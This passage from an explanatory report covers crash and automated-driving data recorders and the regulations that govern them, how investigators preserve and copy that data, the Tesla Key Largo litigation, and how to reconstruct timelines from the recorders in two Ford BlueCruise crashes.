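The European Union has required an EDR in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The technical rules are in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The firing of a pedestrian-protection device, such as a pop-up hood, also triggers this recorder. It must have room for at least three events, and the driver cannot switch it off.

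Published accounts differ on how far back the recorder's data goes. The NTSB gives the period as 30 seconds. The regulation's table requires five seconds at two readings a second, including for the automation fields, and NHTSA described it the same way in 2025. Five seconds is the minimum, so a manufacturer may record more.

Unlike Part 563, the regulation requires the recorder to store the status of each automated function separately, if the car has that function and it is working. The list includes cruise control, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and six categories of automatic steering, which range from low-speed parking to lane changes. Each steering field has one of four values: faulted, off, on but not controlling, or actively controlling. A record like this could show whether automatic steering was still active after a driver pressed the accelerator, which is unclear from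 the published accounts of the Katy crash.

The regulation has no separate value for "overridden", so an overridden function could look the same as one waiting to start. No field records why a function switched off, or whether the driver or the system did it. The regulation also leaves out the date, time and place of the crash, so an investigator has to get those from another source.

A revision under discussion would bring the European recorder closer to the new American one. A draft summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would raise the recording rate to ten readings a second, record the accelerator pedal and the throttle separately, and add a timer for synchronizing records. Another proposal, also listed on the site, would store up to 15 of a driver-assistance system's most recent warnings from the current trip. Governments and industry still disagreed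 about the recording rates in June 2026, according to the site.

### A log of handovers

The DSSAD is part of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a Level 3 feature. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Its DSSAD must log the following:

- activation of the system
- deactivation, and whether the driver used the off control, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake
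- a request for the driver to take over, and the reason, such as a planned or unplanned event, an unavailable or unbuckled driver, or a system failure
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency maneuver
- the start of a minimum-risk maneuver, in which the car brings itself to a safe stop
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle
- a detected collision, and any signal that triggers the EDR

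Each entry has a date and a time to the second. In June 2022, the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments that raised the systems' maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes and data collection (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

A log of this kind can explain a change of control that a crash recording captures only in part. Suppose a car with a Level 3 system issues a takeover request at 9:14:08 p.m. because of unexpected roadwork. The driver turns the wheel at 9:14:17, which deactivates the system, and the car hits a barrier at 9:14:20. A five-second EDR recording begins at 9:14:15, so it shows the wheel turning but not the takeover request nine seconds earlier. Someone with only this recording might conclude that the system had disengaged at the last moment without warning. The DSSAD would show the request, the reason for it, and that the driver took over by turning the wheel.

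The DSSAD does not depend on a crash trigger, so it can also help after a near miss, a speeding ticket or a light collision with a pedestrian. It can show earlier takeover requests from the same trip if newer entries have not overwritten them.

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) cannot replace the event data recorder (EDR), because it does not continuously record speed, pedal position or steering angle. The two records work best together. For example, the DSSAD's entry for the EDR trigger can supply the time of day, which the European EDR does not store.

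Regulation 157 would not have required a DSSAD in either Ford the NTSB investigated, even in Europe, because BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. For most cars with automated steering on the road today, the only records are the EDR and the manufacturer's own data.

China has separate mandatory standards for the two kinds of recorder. GB 39732-2020 covers EDRs, and GB 44497-2024, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers data recording for automated driving. When a field is missing from an American car's data, it is worth asking the manufacturer whether the Chinese or European version records it and whether the American car stores it somewhere else.

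A global regulation on automated driving may eventually include a DSSAD as well. In May 2026, NHTSA described the regulation as still under development. If the United States votes for it, NHTSA must begin a rulemaking to consider the requirements, but that does not guarantee it will adopt them.

### Why US rules require no automation field

Part 563 dates from a time when few cars could steer themselves, and NHTSA designed it mainly around airbags and other crash protection. NHTSA revised the rule in 2024 to carry out an instruction from Congress that concerned only how long EDRs should record. Several commenters asked for driver-assistance fields. NHTSA agreed that more fields "may be beneficial for collision reconstruction" but ruled them outside the rulemaking's scope.

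NHTSA gave a similar answer in 2026, when a group from the engineering association IEEE asked it to adopt a DSSAD standard for Levels 3 to 5. The agency said this would need a new rulemaking.

Those two rules contain no automation fields because their scope was limited, but NHTSA could have started a separate rulemaking to add them. The federal regulatory agenda for fall 2024 included a first step toward adding fields for partial automation to Part 563. NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB describes the reversal without giving a reason for it.

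The NTSB had been asking for such data since 2017, after its investigation of the fatal crash in Williston, Florida. It made three recommendations:

- H-17-37 asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash, including the system's control status and the frequency and duration of its control actions.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make the data readily available to federal investigators.
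- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the systems on.

In 2020, the NTSB kept all three recommendations open but classified the responses to them as unacceptable. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order met part of the third but did not require cars to record anything. In March 2026, the NTSB closed all three as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with new requests.

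The NTSB (2026) sent those requests to NHTSA in a letter dated April 14. One, H-26-2, asks for telematics in new Level 2 cars that would tell the manufacturer about any crash it has to report. The other, H-26-3, asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that new Level 2 cars record at least:

- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, and whether it refused an attempt to activate it
- alerts to the driver
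- faults in automatic emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane-departure prevention, lane centering, the partial automation system itself, and any other system considered necessary

NHTSA's May 2026 rule came out five weeks later. It amended Part 563, but only to delay and phase in the longer recording period.

An investigator would learn much more about the system's state from the data on the new list than from what Part 563 requires now. But the list omits the system's control actions, which the NTSB asked for in 2017, and the reason a system switched off. A car could record every item on the list and still not record whether the system had commanded a turn, or whether the driver or the system had ended the automated steering. NHTSA could add those fields, since the NTSB presented its list as a minimum.

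## Securing the records before they are lost

A car may mark its own copy of a crash recording for deletion moments after the crash. A mechanic may later switch on a damaged module, or an insurer may sell the wreck for scrap. Knowing what a recorder keeps is of little use to an investigator who reaches it too late or handles it badly. The work goes in this order:

1. Learn that the incident happened.
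2. List every place where data may be.
3. Send a preservation demand to everyone who holds data.
4. Keep power and networks off the modules.
5. Copy the storage bit by bit.
6. Decode the copy.

### Learning that a crash happened

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. Until then, it had no reason to suspend any routine deletion of data from those cars. An investigator should notify the manufacturer of a crash as soon as possible rather than assume it already knows.

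Tesla usually finds out sooner, because many of its cars report crashes by radio (telematics). This difference distorts the Standing General Order statistics, in which Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the Level 2 crash reports. Telematics was the source for most of Tesla's 2,439 reports. Without it, Tesla would have filed a minimum of 415 reports about the same crashes. The actual number would have been higher, because drivers, police or lawyers would have told the company about some of the remaining crashes.

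The counts are also not rates, so comparing the safety of two systems would require knowing how many miles people drove with each one engaged, and on what kinds of road. A manufacturer with few reports may have a safe system, few customers who use it, or no way of hearing about crashes. Because a manufacturer may not hear about a particular crash, the absence of a report is not evidence that the automation was off.

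### From the list to the copy

The list of places to look for records should include the airbag module, the driver-assistance computer, the center screen's computer, any driver-monitoring module, and the phones of the people in the car. Outside the car, the manufacturer and its suppliers may hold uploaded data, and other vehicles or nearby buildings may have video. The list should also name whoever has the wreck, which may be a police force, a towing company or an insurer. An investigator who finds nothing at one holder should try the others, because one of them may have a copy.

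A preservation demand is a letter that tells a holder of records what to keep. It should give the vehicle identification number and the time and time zone of the crash. It should cover raw files and video, as well as the server logs that show when the holder received, moved or deleted them. It should also ask the holder to suspend automatic deletion and confirm in writing that it has done so.

Leaving automatic deletion on can destroy a lot of evidence. *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020), a case summary by the law firm Orrick, describes a suit by the self-driving company WeRide against a rival, AllRide. AllRide had failed to turn off auto-delete on its email server and lost its emails from before mid-March 2019. The judge struck out the defenses of AllRide and two individual defendants and entered default against all three.

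In US civil cases, the duty to preserve data generally begins when a party should expect litigation. The judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016) that the rules "do not demand perfection". An early letter makes it harder for a company to argue later that it had no reason to expect a claim.

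Keeping the modules switched off and disconnected from networks protects their data. A module that starts up may install an update, begin a new recording or finish a deletion scheduled before the crash, and each of these can overwrite evidence. If it is connected to a network, the manufacturer's servers can also send it new instructions. Investigators can read some modules only while they are running, so the parties should agree beforehand on who will switch these on and which connections to disable.

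An ordinary copy captures only the files that the computer still lists. When a computer deletes a file, it often removes the listing and leaves the contents in place until it needs the space. A bit-by-bit copy, also called a forensic copy, includes that space. The examiner blocks all writing to the original, then calculates a hash, a short value computed from all the data, for both the original and the copy. Matching hashes show that the copy is exact, and anyone can recalculate the copy's hash later to check that nobody has altered it.

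Decoding turns the raw data into speeds, pedal positions and video. It comes last because decoding software can be wrong or out of date. Someone working from a copy can decode it again with another tool, and an opposing expert can start from the same data. If the storage is encrypted, even an exact copy may be unreadable without the manufacturer's help.

### The Key Largo crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the plaintiffs did not get a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer until five and a half years after the crash. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted.

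On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road in Key Largo that ends at a T intersection. On such roads, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the stop sign without braking and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

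McGee told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking", and told police he had been using cruise control. Investigators could not determine the state of each Autopilot function from either statement. They needed the package of data that the car's computer assembles after a crash, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot. Tesla can use it to make an "augmented video" showing what the car's systems detected and commanded.

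In the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui trace the snapshot through court records and testimony. The car uploaded it to Tesla immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. Moments later, the car "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion, which was standard practice for Teslas. The contents would stay on the chip only until something overwrote them.

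About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol went to a Tesla service center for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. He brought two parts from the wreck, the media control unit (the computer behind the center screen) and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla and downloaded data to a thumb drive, but told Riso that the data were corrupted.

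The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that powering up the unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, on the storage that held the snapshot. The snapshot survived, but nobody had copied it first, so an update could have destroyed it.

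### The search and the recovery

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. According to Judge Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla then found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Tesla said its system normally indexes an incoming snapshot under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then splits it into separate files and indexes those under an ID for the trip. The company said it found neither ID and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

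A missing index entry was weak evidence that the upload had failed, because the files could have arrived without a working entry. The Autopilot unit could have shown whether the upload had succeeded, since it held a record of Tesla's confirmation. Tesla said it could not access the unit because it understood that the Highway Patrol had it. After two court hearings in 2024, Tesla still said it had no more data to produce.

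In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both units from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly. He later told the Post that he would give the same advice if he "wanted to destroy evidence". The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data himself.

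That October, greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the unit's storage on his laptop. Within minutes he found the key data, marked for deletion, and the record showing that Tesla had received the snapshot. Over the next few days he used the data to make an augmented video. Tesla then admitted that it had held the snapshot on its servers since the beginning of the case.

According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's system splits each package into separate files, so a person may have deleted the package while the files survived elsewhere. The published accounts do not establish whether this happened.

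The method may not work for newer cars. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla had tightened its controls and that he would not be able to extract the data after a similar crash today. An investigator would then depend more on the manufacturer's copy, so it would be even more important to demand early that the manufacturer preserve it.

### What the recovered data showed

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it sounded no warning about them and never applied its emergency brakes. The augmented video shows it detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The car was also planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

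Both sides said the video supported them. Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, called it "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said it showed that the car failed to warn its driver that the road was ending.

At a steady 62 mph (about 91 feet per second), the car covered the last 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier stopped-truck example, a driver would need about 320 feet to stop, so a warning at 170 feet would have come too late to stop in time. But McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away. Tesla's argument that he had time to stop is sound, although it depends more on the view through the windshield than on the detections in the video.

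Under the same assumptions, an automated system that began braking hard at 170 feet would still have hit the Tahoe, but at about 17 mph instead of 62. The plaintiffs also argued, from log data that Tesla had produced late, that the car's radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. If so, the car had enough room to stop completely.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. A detection in a log therefore doesn't prove that the braking system could have acted on it. Whether Tesla should have designed the system to do so is a separate question. Tesla argued that automatic braking in 2019 was meant only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and new crashes. It also said that no car on sale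 in 2019 could have avoided the crash under those conditions.

### Whether the accelerator had overridden Autopilot

The two sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the accelerator by up to 20 percent, that McGee had not pressed it further, and that he had overridden the 45 mph limit. They disagreed about whether the override had temporarily disabled the separate automatic emergency braking and the rest of Autopilot's speed control, including its ability to slow down for obstacles.

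The car's records show that about 66 seconds before the crash, it displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. That alert appears after six seconds of override, so McGee had probably been pressing the pedal for more than a minute. The car kept steering during this time, as Tesla had designed it to.

Tesla argued after the trial that McGee, not the car, was driving in the final moments. It pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. This evidence supports a finding that he had overridden the cruise control, but it does not show that he was steering, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while the system turns it.

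The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, goes further and argues that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car. This claim is too broad, because the automatic steering was still working. According to the trial evidence described earlier, pressing the accelerator also left emergency braking and collision warnings on. If so, emergency braking was available but did not act, and the reason must lie in its design or its sensors.

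Autopilot then aborted 1.65 seconds before the crash, showing a visual alert without indicating a cause. Autopilot was therefore off under the impact rule. The relevant instant under the last-chance rule is about 3.5 seconds before impact, when automatic steering was engaged and the driver was overriding at least part of the speed control.

The verdict did not resolve the dispute about braking. The plaintiffs had also argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such roads, monitored their attention better and given clearer warnings. The jury could have found Tesla partly responsible on any of those grounds without deciding what pressing the accelerator had disabled.

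### The sanctions order, the verdict and the appeal

Before the trial, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. Tesla said it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent one, in circumstances it had never encountered. Smith told the Post that the company had been "clumsy".

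On April 14, 2025, Judge Bloom ruled that there was not enough evidence that Tesla had willfully withheld the data or tried to destroy evidence, though she wrote that it could have searched more carefully. She also noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months before the trial.

She did find a "negligent failure" to locate and produce the data on time. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable fees and costs for producing, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the augmented video, including lawyers and experts. The payment could not have replaced the snapshot if someone had overwritten it.

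In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The data dispute may have affected that result. Tesla asked for a new trial partly on this ground, arguing that its handling of the data after the crash had no bearing on whether the car was defective. Its motion complained that three witnesses had testified only about the data dispute, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used the missing data in closing arguments as evidence of "consciousness of guilt". Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told reporters she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Her comment is not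 evidence of how the jurors reasoned, and Judge Bloom had found no deliberate concealment.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. In a decision that became public on February 20, 2026, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

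Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief on July 9, arguing that the verdict and the punitive damages violate Florida law. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief the same day, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want it to eliminate the punitive damages or limit them to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or just under $130 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

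The Electrek article also wrongly states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. That ruling came from a different case. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit* describes it as an order by Judge Michael A. Robinson in a suit over a 2021 Model 3 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, confirms that a Florida state judge issued the order, whereas *Benavides* is a federal case. Citing the October order as a finding about the Key Largo data would contradict Judge Bloom's ruling.

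The state case concerned suspension and steering, and the missing material was mainly about vehicle testing. Judge Robinson found that Tesla had intentionally removed the file names and metadata (information such as a file's date and author) from more than 123,000 pages, which made the pages "virtually useless" to the families. A preservation demand should therefore ask the holder to keep files in their original format, with names and metadata intact.

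## Building one timeline from several recorders

No single recorder captured the whole of either 2024 BlueCruise crash. An investigator has to place fragments from several recorders on one time scale and work out how far off each one's timing could be. Otherwise, events from different recorders may appear in the wrong order.

### What each San Antonio record covered

Ford collected two kinds of telematics from this car. A driving-data feed, which the NTSB calls Telematic One, logged speed and driving mode once a second on highways that Ford has approved for hands-free driving. A driver-attention feed, Telematic Two, sent a row of data when something changed in the driver-monitoring system, such as the start of an alert. The car therefore had five possible sources:

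| Record | Period covered | Readings | Findings that rest on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Last 5 s and the impact | 5 or 10 a second | Speed; no pedal use or evasive steering; automatic braking enabled but not requested |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 s and 1 s after impact | 5 a second | Where the driver was looking; no alerts in the last 5 s |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | None | None |
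| Driving-data feed | About 10 minutes, ending 5 min 30 s before impact | 1 a second | Earlier changes of driving mode |
| Driver-attention feed | From about 25 minutes to 6 s before impact | When something changed | Eyes-off-road alerts 29 s and 8 s before impact, in hands-free mode |

NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) agrees with the NTSB that the event data recorders from both crashes show no sign of braking or evasive steering.

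The airbag module has no field for BlueCruise, so evidence that it was engaged has to come from other records. The driver-attention feed shows the car in hands-free mode at the alert eight seconds before impact. The driver-monitoring module then saved data from the crash, which it does only when BlueCruise is engaged. Together with the driver's statement to police, these records are good evidence that BlueCruise was on at impact. The evidence that the car was still in hands-free mode at impact is slightly weaker, because the module saves data in hands-required mode too.

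The BlueCruise module should have kept two seconds of data from before the crash, including whether the sensors had detected the Honda. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of electrical power had prevented the module from saving the data. But police photographs and body camera footage showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power.

The flashing lights are consistent with Ford's explanation, because one module can lose power while another circuit keeps working. The battery's charge status might have helped, but investigators could not read the infotainment module that held it. The NTSB could not determine why the recording failed.

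Only the BlueCruise module records collision-warning requests, so without its recording nobody can tell whether the San Antonio car requested one. The NTSB nevertheless writes that the warning system "began to engage only in the Philadelphia crash". The correct entry for San Antonio is "unknown". The driver told Ford that he did not recall any alerts, but the driver-attention feed shows two in the last half minute, so his memory cannot establish whether the car requested a collision warning.

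Photographs also need careful interpretation. The driver-monitoring module photographed the San Antonio driver once, two seconds before impact. His hands were not visible, and the NTSB later cites the picture as evidence that he was not touching the wheel. In the equivalent picture from Philadelphia, the steering wheel was just outside the frame. If the San Antonio camera had a similar view, the driver could have had a hand on the wheel that the picture didn't show.

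### Choosing a reference clock

The best reference point for a crash is usually the moment the airbag module triggers, because it marks a physical event and prompts the other modules to save their data. The trigger comes slightly after first contact, but the NTSB treats them as simultaneous, which is reasonable when most of the other readings are a fifth of a second apart.

A collision can also align the recorders of two different cars. In Philadelphia, the Elantra's airbag module started its own count when the Ford hit the car from behind, and the front airbag deployed 0.16 seconds later. Front airbags don't usually deploy in rear-end collisions, so the NTSB concluded that the Elantra had been pushed into the Prius by then. The Prius's recorder held three events, but none was this crash, probably because the ignition was off.

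Ford's telematics use the time of day instead of counting from the impact. The NTSB placed the driver-attention feed on the timeline by matching the feed's timestamps to the driver-monitoring module's clock, which gave the time of the Philadelphia crash as 3:16:11 a.m. The feed's timestamps are in hours, minutes and seconds. If both clocks drop fractions of a second, an interval calculated from their times can be wrong by almost a second, even when the clocks agree.

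An event that appears in both records would show whether the clocks agree, but the records shared no event in either crash. The San Antonio feed ended six seconds before impact, and the module's recording began one second later. In Philadelphia, the gap was 18 seconds.

Two less precise checks are still possible:

- **Ignition time.** The Philadelphia airbag module recorded that the crash happened in the 16th minute after the ignition came on. The feed's first row is from 15 minutes and 52 seconds before impact, which fits. A mismatch of several minutes would have shown up here, but a mismatch of a few seconds might not.
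- **The last San Antonio alert.** The feed places this alert eight seconds before impact. The driver-monitoring module recorded no alerts in the last five seconds, so the true time cannot be more than three seconds later than the feed suggests.

### Carrying the error

Each entry on the timeline needs a margin of error. The order of two events is certain only if the time between them is greater than the sum of their margins. For example, one clock might put a steering input 10 seconds before impact, and another might put a system alert 8.5 seconds before impact. If each clock could be wrong by one second in either direction, the margins add up to two seconds, which is more than the 1.5 seconds between the events. The input may have come at 9 seconds and the alert at 9.5, which would put the alert first.

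Two events from the same recorder do not have this problem because they share any clock error, so it makes sense to establish as much of the order as possible within each record before comparing records.

Here is the end of the San Antonio timeline with the margins included:

| Time before impact | Event | Source | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 s | Eyes-off-road alert, after 5 or 8 s of looking away | Driver-attention feed | At least 1 s |
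| 5 to 15 s | Car ahead changes lanes to avoid the Honda | Its driver's estimate | Already in the range |
| 8 s | Eyes-off-road alert, after 5 or 8 s of looking away | Driver-attention feed | At least 1 s |
| 5 s to impact | Driver looks at the center screen for about 4 s in total | Driver-monitoring module | About 0.2 s for each glance |
| 0 | Impact at 74.7 mph | Airbag module | Reference |

The system alerts the driver after five seconds of looking away, or after eight if the driver is looking at the instrument panel, because it then gives a visual warning first. The feed does not show which delay applied. The driver therefore looked away either 13 or 16 seconds before impact in the lead-up to the later alert.

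The car ahead may have changed lanes during that time, and if so, the driver probably missed a useful clue. But if it changed lanes six seconds before impact, no record shows where he was looking at that moment. The NTSB is right to say only that the lane change may have happened while he was distracted.

Laying out the events this way also exposes an error in the NTSB's report, which states that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That figure adds the two long glances, of five or eight seconds each, to the four seconds at the end. But the glance that caused the alert at 29 seconds happened almost entirely before the 30-second period began, so only about one second of it should count.

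The records therefore show that the driver looked away for about 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds, plus however long he took to look back at the road after each alert. This is still strong evidence of distraction, but the NTSB's figure is unsuitable for calculating the share of time he spent looking at the road.

### When clocks disagree about the time of day

The Pennsylvania State Police put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., while the NTSB, using the car's data, put it at 3:16. For San Antonio, the NTSB's preliminary account gives "about 9:50 p.m." and the final report gives 9:48. These differences matter when an investigator adds evidence from outside the car, such as phone records, but they don't affect the last few seconds of the timeline, which are counted back from the impact.

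The Philadelphia driver's phone made a five-second call at 3:07 a.m. The NTSB puts the call about nine minutes before the crash and concludes that the car's ignition was already on. If the police time is correct and the car's clock was four minutes slow, the call came about 13 minutes before the crash. The feed starts almost 16 minutes before the crash, so the ignition was on during the call either way. Doing the calculation with both times shows which conclusions depend on the clock.

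If a call center logged the car's automatic emergency call, the timestamp would have provided an independent check on the car's clock. According to Ford, the car's system started the call about two seconds after impact and completed it about seven minutes later. The NTSB could not confirm that Philadelphia's emergency services received the call. Ford suggested that it might have gone to a call center in New Jersey, but investigators did not review the records there.

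The same call shows how a speed recorded without an exact time can mislead. The car hit the Elantra at more than 72 mph, and the BlueCruise module recorded 68.5 mph a fifth of a second later. The call's recorded message, however, would have given the operator a crash speed of 64 mph. The NTSB suggests that the system captured this lower speed shortly after the crash. Without that timing, the figure could be mistaken for confirmation of the top speed that the driver gave police.

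### Changes between readings

A recorder that takes readings at intervals cannot give the exact time of a change. If a value is "off" in one reading and "on" in the next, it changed somewhere between them. At five readings a second, that window is 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 72 mph travels 21 feet. At one reading a second, as in the driving-data feed, the window is one second and the car travels 106 feet.

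The timeline should give the full range of times when an event could have occurred. In one passage, the NTSB puts the Philadelphia car's warning request at "0.2 seconds before impact", but that is only the earliest possible time.

Sampling also affects how long something seems to last. In the final five seconds in San Antonio, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A glance recorded as 0.4 seconds is two readings in a row, so it could have lasted anywhere from just over 0.2 to just under 0.6 seconds.

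The driver-attention feed is harder to interpret because it doesn't add rows at fixed intervals. Its last row from Philadelphia, 23 seconds before impact, shows hands-free mode. The next direct record of the mode is in the BlueCruise module, which also shows hands-free mode from two seconds before impact. If the feed adds a row at every change of mode, the absence of rows between those two records means that the mode stayed the same.

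Some of the Philadelphia rows suggest that it does, because the mode changed in them while the gaze and warning fields did not. But the San Antonio feed has no rows from the last six seconds, when the driver's gaze switched between the screen and the road five times. Either brief glances do not produce a row or the car never sent the last rows. A missing row is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

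The driver-monitoring module helps to fill this gap. It recorded that cruise control was active during the last five seconds before impact. That period includes the driver's last chance to stop, which came about 3.8 seconds before impact for a car at 72 mph, under the assumptions used earlier. BlueCruise's hands-free mode is much more likely to have stayed on throughout than to have switched off and back on before the two-second recording began, because the driver would have had to apply force to the wheel to reactivate it.

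### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car saved data from the crash. The table below shows its readings and the Ford's distance from the Elantra at each one, calculated by adding up how far the Ford traveled between that reading and the impact.

| Time from impact | Speed (mph) | Calculated distance to the Elantra | Recorded distance to vehicle ahead | Recorded type | Warning requested |
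|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 s | 71.1 | 64 m | 71 m | Moving | No |
| −1.8 s | 71.0 | 57 m | 71 m | Moving | No |
| −1.6 s | 70.9 | 51 m | No vehicle | Moving | No |
| −1.4 s | 70.8 | 45 m | No vehicle | Moving | No |
| −1.2 s | 70.7 | 38 m | No vehicle | Moving | No |
| −1.0 s | 70.9 | 32 m | No vehicle | Moving | No |
| −0.8 s | 71.2 | 26 m | No vehicle | Moving | No |
| −0.6 s | 71.5 | 19 m | No vehicle | Moving | No |
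| −0.4 s | 71.7 | 13 m | 15 m | Stationary | No |
| −0.2 s | 72.0 | 6 m | 8 m | Stationary | No |
| 0 | 72.3 | 0 m | 0 m | Stationary | Yes |
| +0.2 s | 68.5 | – | No vehicle | Moving | Yes |

The vehicle recorded at the start was a different one from the Elantra, about 7 meters farther away and 4.65 meters to the right, in the center lane. The NTSB identified it as probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars, and tire marks at the scene support this. Because the recording starts so late, investigators could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes or how long it had blocked the Ford driver's view.

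An investigator should check whether the recorded numbers are physically possible before relying on them. Between 0.4 and 0.2 seconds before impact, the recorded distance to the Elantra falls by 7 meters, from 15 to 8. A car at 72 mph travels about 6.4 meters in that time. But the module appears to store distances in whole meters, so the true change could be anything from 6 to 8 meters, which is consistent with that speed.

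Both distances are also about 2 meters longer than the calculated ones. A timing difference of around 0.06 seconds would explain most of this, as would a sensor that measured to a point farther inside the Elantra. Either effect would be too small to change the main findings.

The same check gives a worse result for the Genesis. The module recorded a time to collision of 7.3 seconds as well as the distance, and together they imply that the Ford was closing on the Genesis at about 22 mph. From this, the NTSB estimated the Genesis's speed at 48 to 49 mph. At that closing speed, the distance should have fallen by about 2 meters between the first two readings, but both are 71 meters, and rounding can hide a change of 1 meter at most. The speed estimate is therefore too doubtful to support a judgment about how the Genesis driver behaved.

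The speed column also shows that the Ford gained 1.6 mph in the last 1.2 seconds, although the airbag module recorded no pressure on the accelerator. Cruise control was active, so it was probably adding speed after the Genesis left the lane. The NTSB describes the speed as steady, which is fair for the crash as a whole.

### Values that look like observations

The module stores "Moving" as the default value when it has detected nothing, so the six consecutive "Moving" readings from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact don't by themselves show that the Ford was following a moving vehicle. The last row of the table makes the default obvious, because it has "No vehicle" and "Moving" together just after the Ford had hit the Elantra.

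"No vehicle" can also mislead, because it means only that the system had not detected a vehicle within 150 meters, and the lane may not have been empty. One second before impact, when the module recorded "No vehicle", its own forward-facing camera photographed the Elantra about 100 feet ahead.

The module also rated its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. It recorded 0 in every row, including those with no detected vehicle. The NTSB takes the zeros for the Elantra to mean low confidence. This fits the lack of braking, but a zero could also mean that the system had not produced a rating.

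An investigator needs the manufacturer's definition of each field to recognize default values. If there is no definition, the investigator can check what the field contains when the true value is known, such as just after a collision or while the car is parked.

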